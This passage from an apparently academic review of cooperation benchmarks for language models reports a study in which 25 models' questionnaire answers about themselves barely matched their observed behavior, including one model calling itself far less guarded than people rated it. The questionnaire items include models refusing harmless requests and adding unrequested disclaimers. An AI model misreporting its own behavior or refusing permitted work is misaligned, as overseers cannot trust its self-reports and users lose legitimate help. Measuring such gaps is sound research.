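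Cooperation and negotiation benchmarks also tend to differ in format, since most prisoner's dilemmas use labeled moves and most negotiation tests use free text. If models rank differently on the two, the cause could be the format or the difference between cooperation and negotiation. Separating these explanations would take a multitrait-multimethod design, which would test both skills in both formats.

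### Questionnaires and observed behavior

Models' answers about themselves are a poor guide to what they do, although asking them is easier than having them play games. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave a 300-item questionnaire 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers. Earlier studies had used personality tests written for people, so a mismatch between answers and behavior might have arisen simply because human traits don't suit AI models. Contreras wrote items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

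The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards. Its factors had reliabilities of at least 0.93, and the same five appeared in both halves of the data.

Contreras then had each model respond to 20 ordinary user requests five times. A group of 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

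| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | Questionnaire and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so the models did differ, but their questionnaire answers mostly didn't reflect those differences. Guardedness is the clearest case because it had the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, or about 0.7 after correcting for noise in both measures. But with 25 models, the uncorrected correlation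 is not clearly different from zero.

On some of the questionnaire's items, models rated statements about themselves, and on others they said what they would do in a described situation. Both kinds of item covered the same behaviors, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07).

On responsiveness, the questionnaire agreed much better with the AI judges than with people, even after Contreras controlled for the length and formatting of the responses. This difference is only just significant, and it is one of several that could have appeared by chance. If it is real, two AI-based measures can agree with each other while both miss part of what people see, which is a concern for suites that use AI judges. *PieArena*'s reputation scores also come from an AI judge, although Zhu and colleagues checked them against human ratings.

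Cooperation isn't one of Contreras's five traits, so the study doesn't show that models misjudge how cooperative they are. People's self-reports can differ from their behavior too. In the London study, people's accounts of their past good deeds were only weakly related to how they played.

### Why models are harder to compare than people

The human studies had far more participants than the AI studies have models. If models' results in different cooperation games correlated at 0.21, as they did for Blanco and colleagues' participants, a study would need about 175 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Affonso's battery covers 25 models, and Desai and colleagues' comparison covers 53.

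Models are also not independent, and Affonso's come from only seven companies. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models instead of individual ones when calculating confidence intervals. Contreras repeated the analysis leaving out each developer in turn, and no conclusion changed. Both checks require many families, which most cooperation suites don't have.

A correlation among people also describes a population that changes slowly, so Reigstad and colleagues could look for the same pattern in four countries. No comparable population of models exists, so correlations among models depend more on which ones a study includes.

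Stability over time also means something different for models. Peysakhovich and colleagues could retest the same people after four months. Retesting an unchanged model would mainly measure the test's reliability, and after four months its developer may have replaced it with a successor that behaves differently, as happened with OpenAI's Mini models in Affonso's games. All eight models in Rehm's 2026 fishery came out after *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced the simulation in 2024, so no individual model's results can be compared across the two studies.

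The relationships between tests may persist as new models replace old ones. When Desai and colleagues analyzed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later, their main findings held in both groups.

Yamagishi and colleagues had to wait months between games to keep one from influencing the next, but a model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last game. Researchers can therefore give one model hundreds of games in any order and remove nearly all the random noise from its scores. This would make each correlation more accurate but would not increase the number of models.
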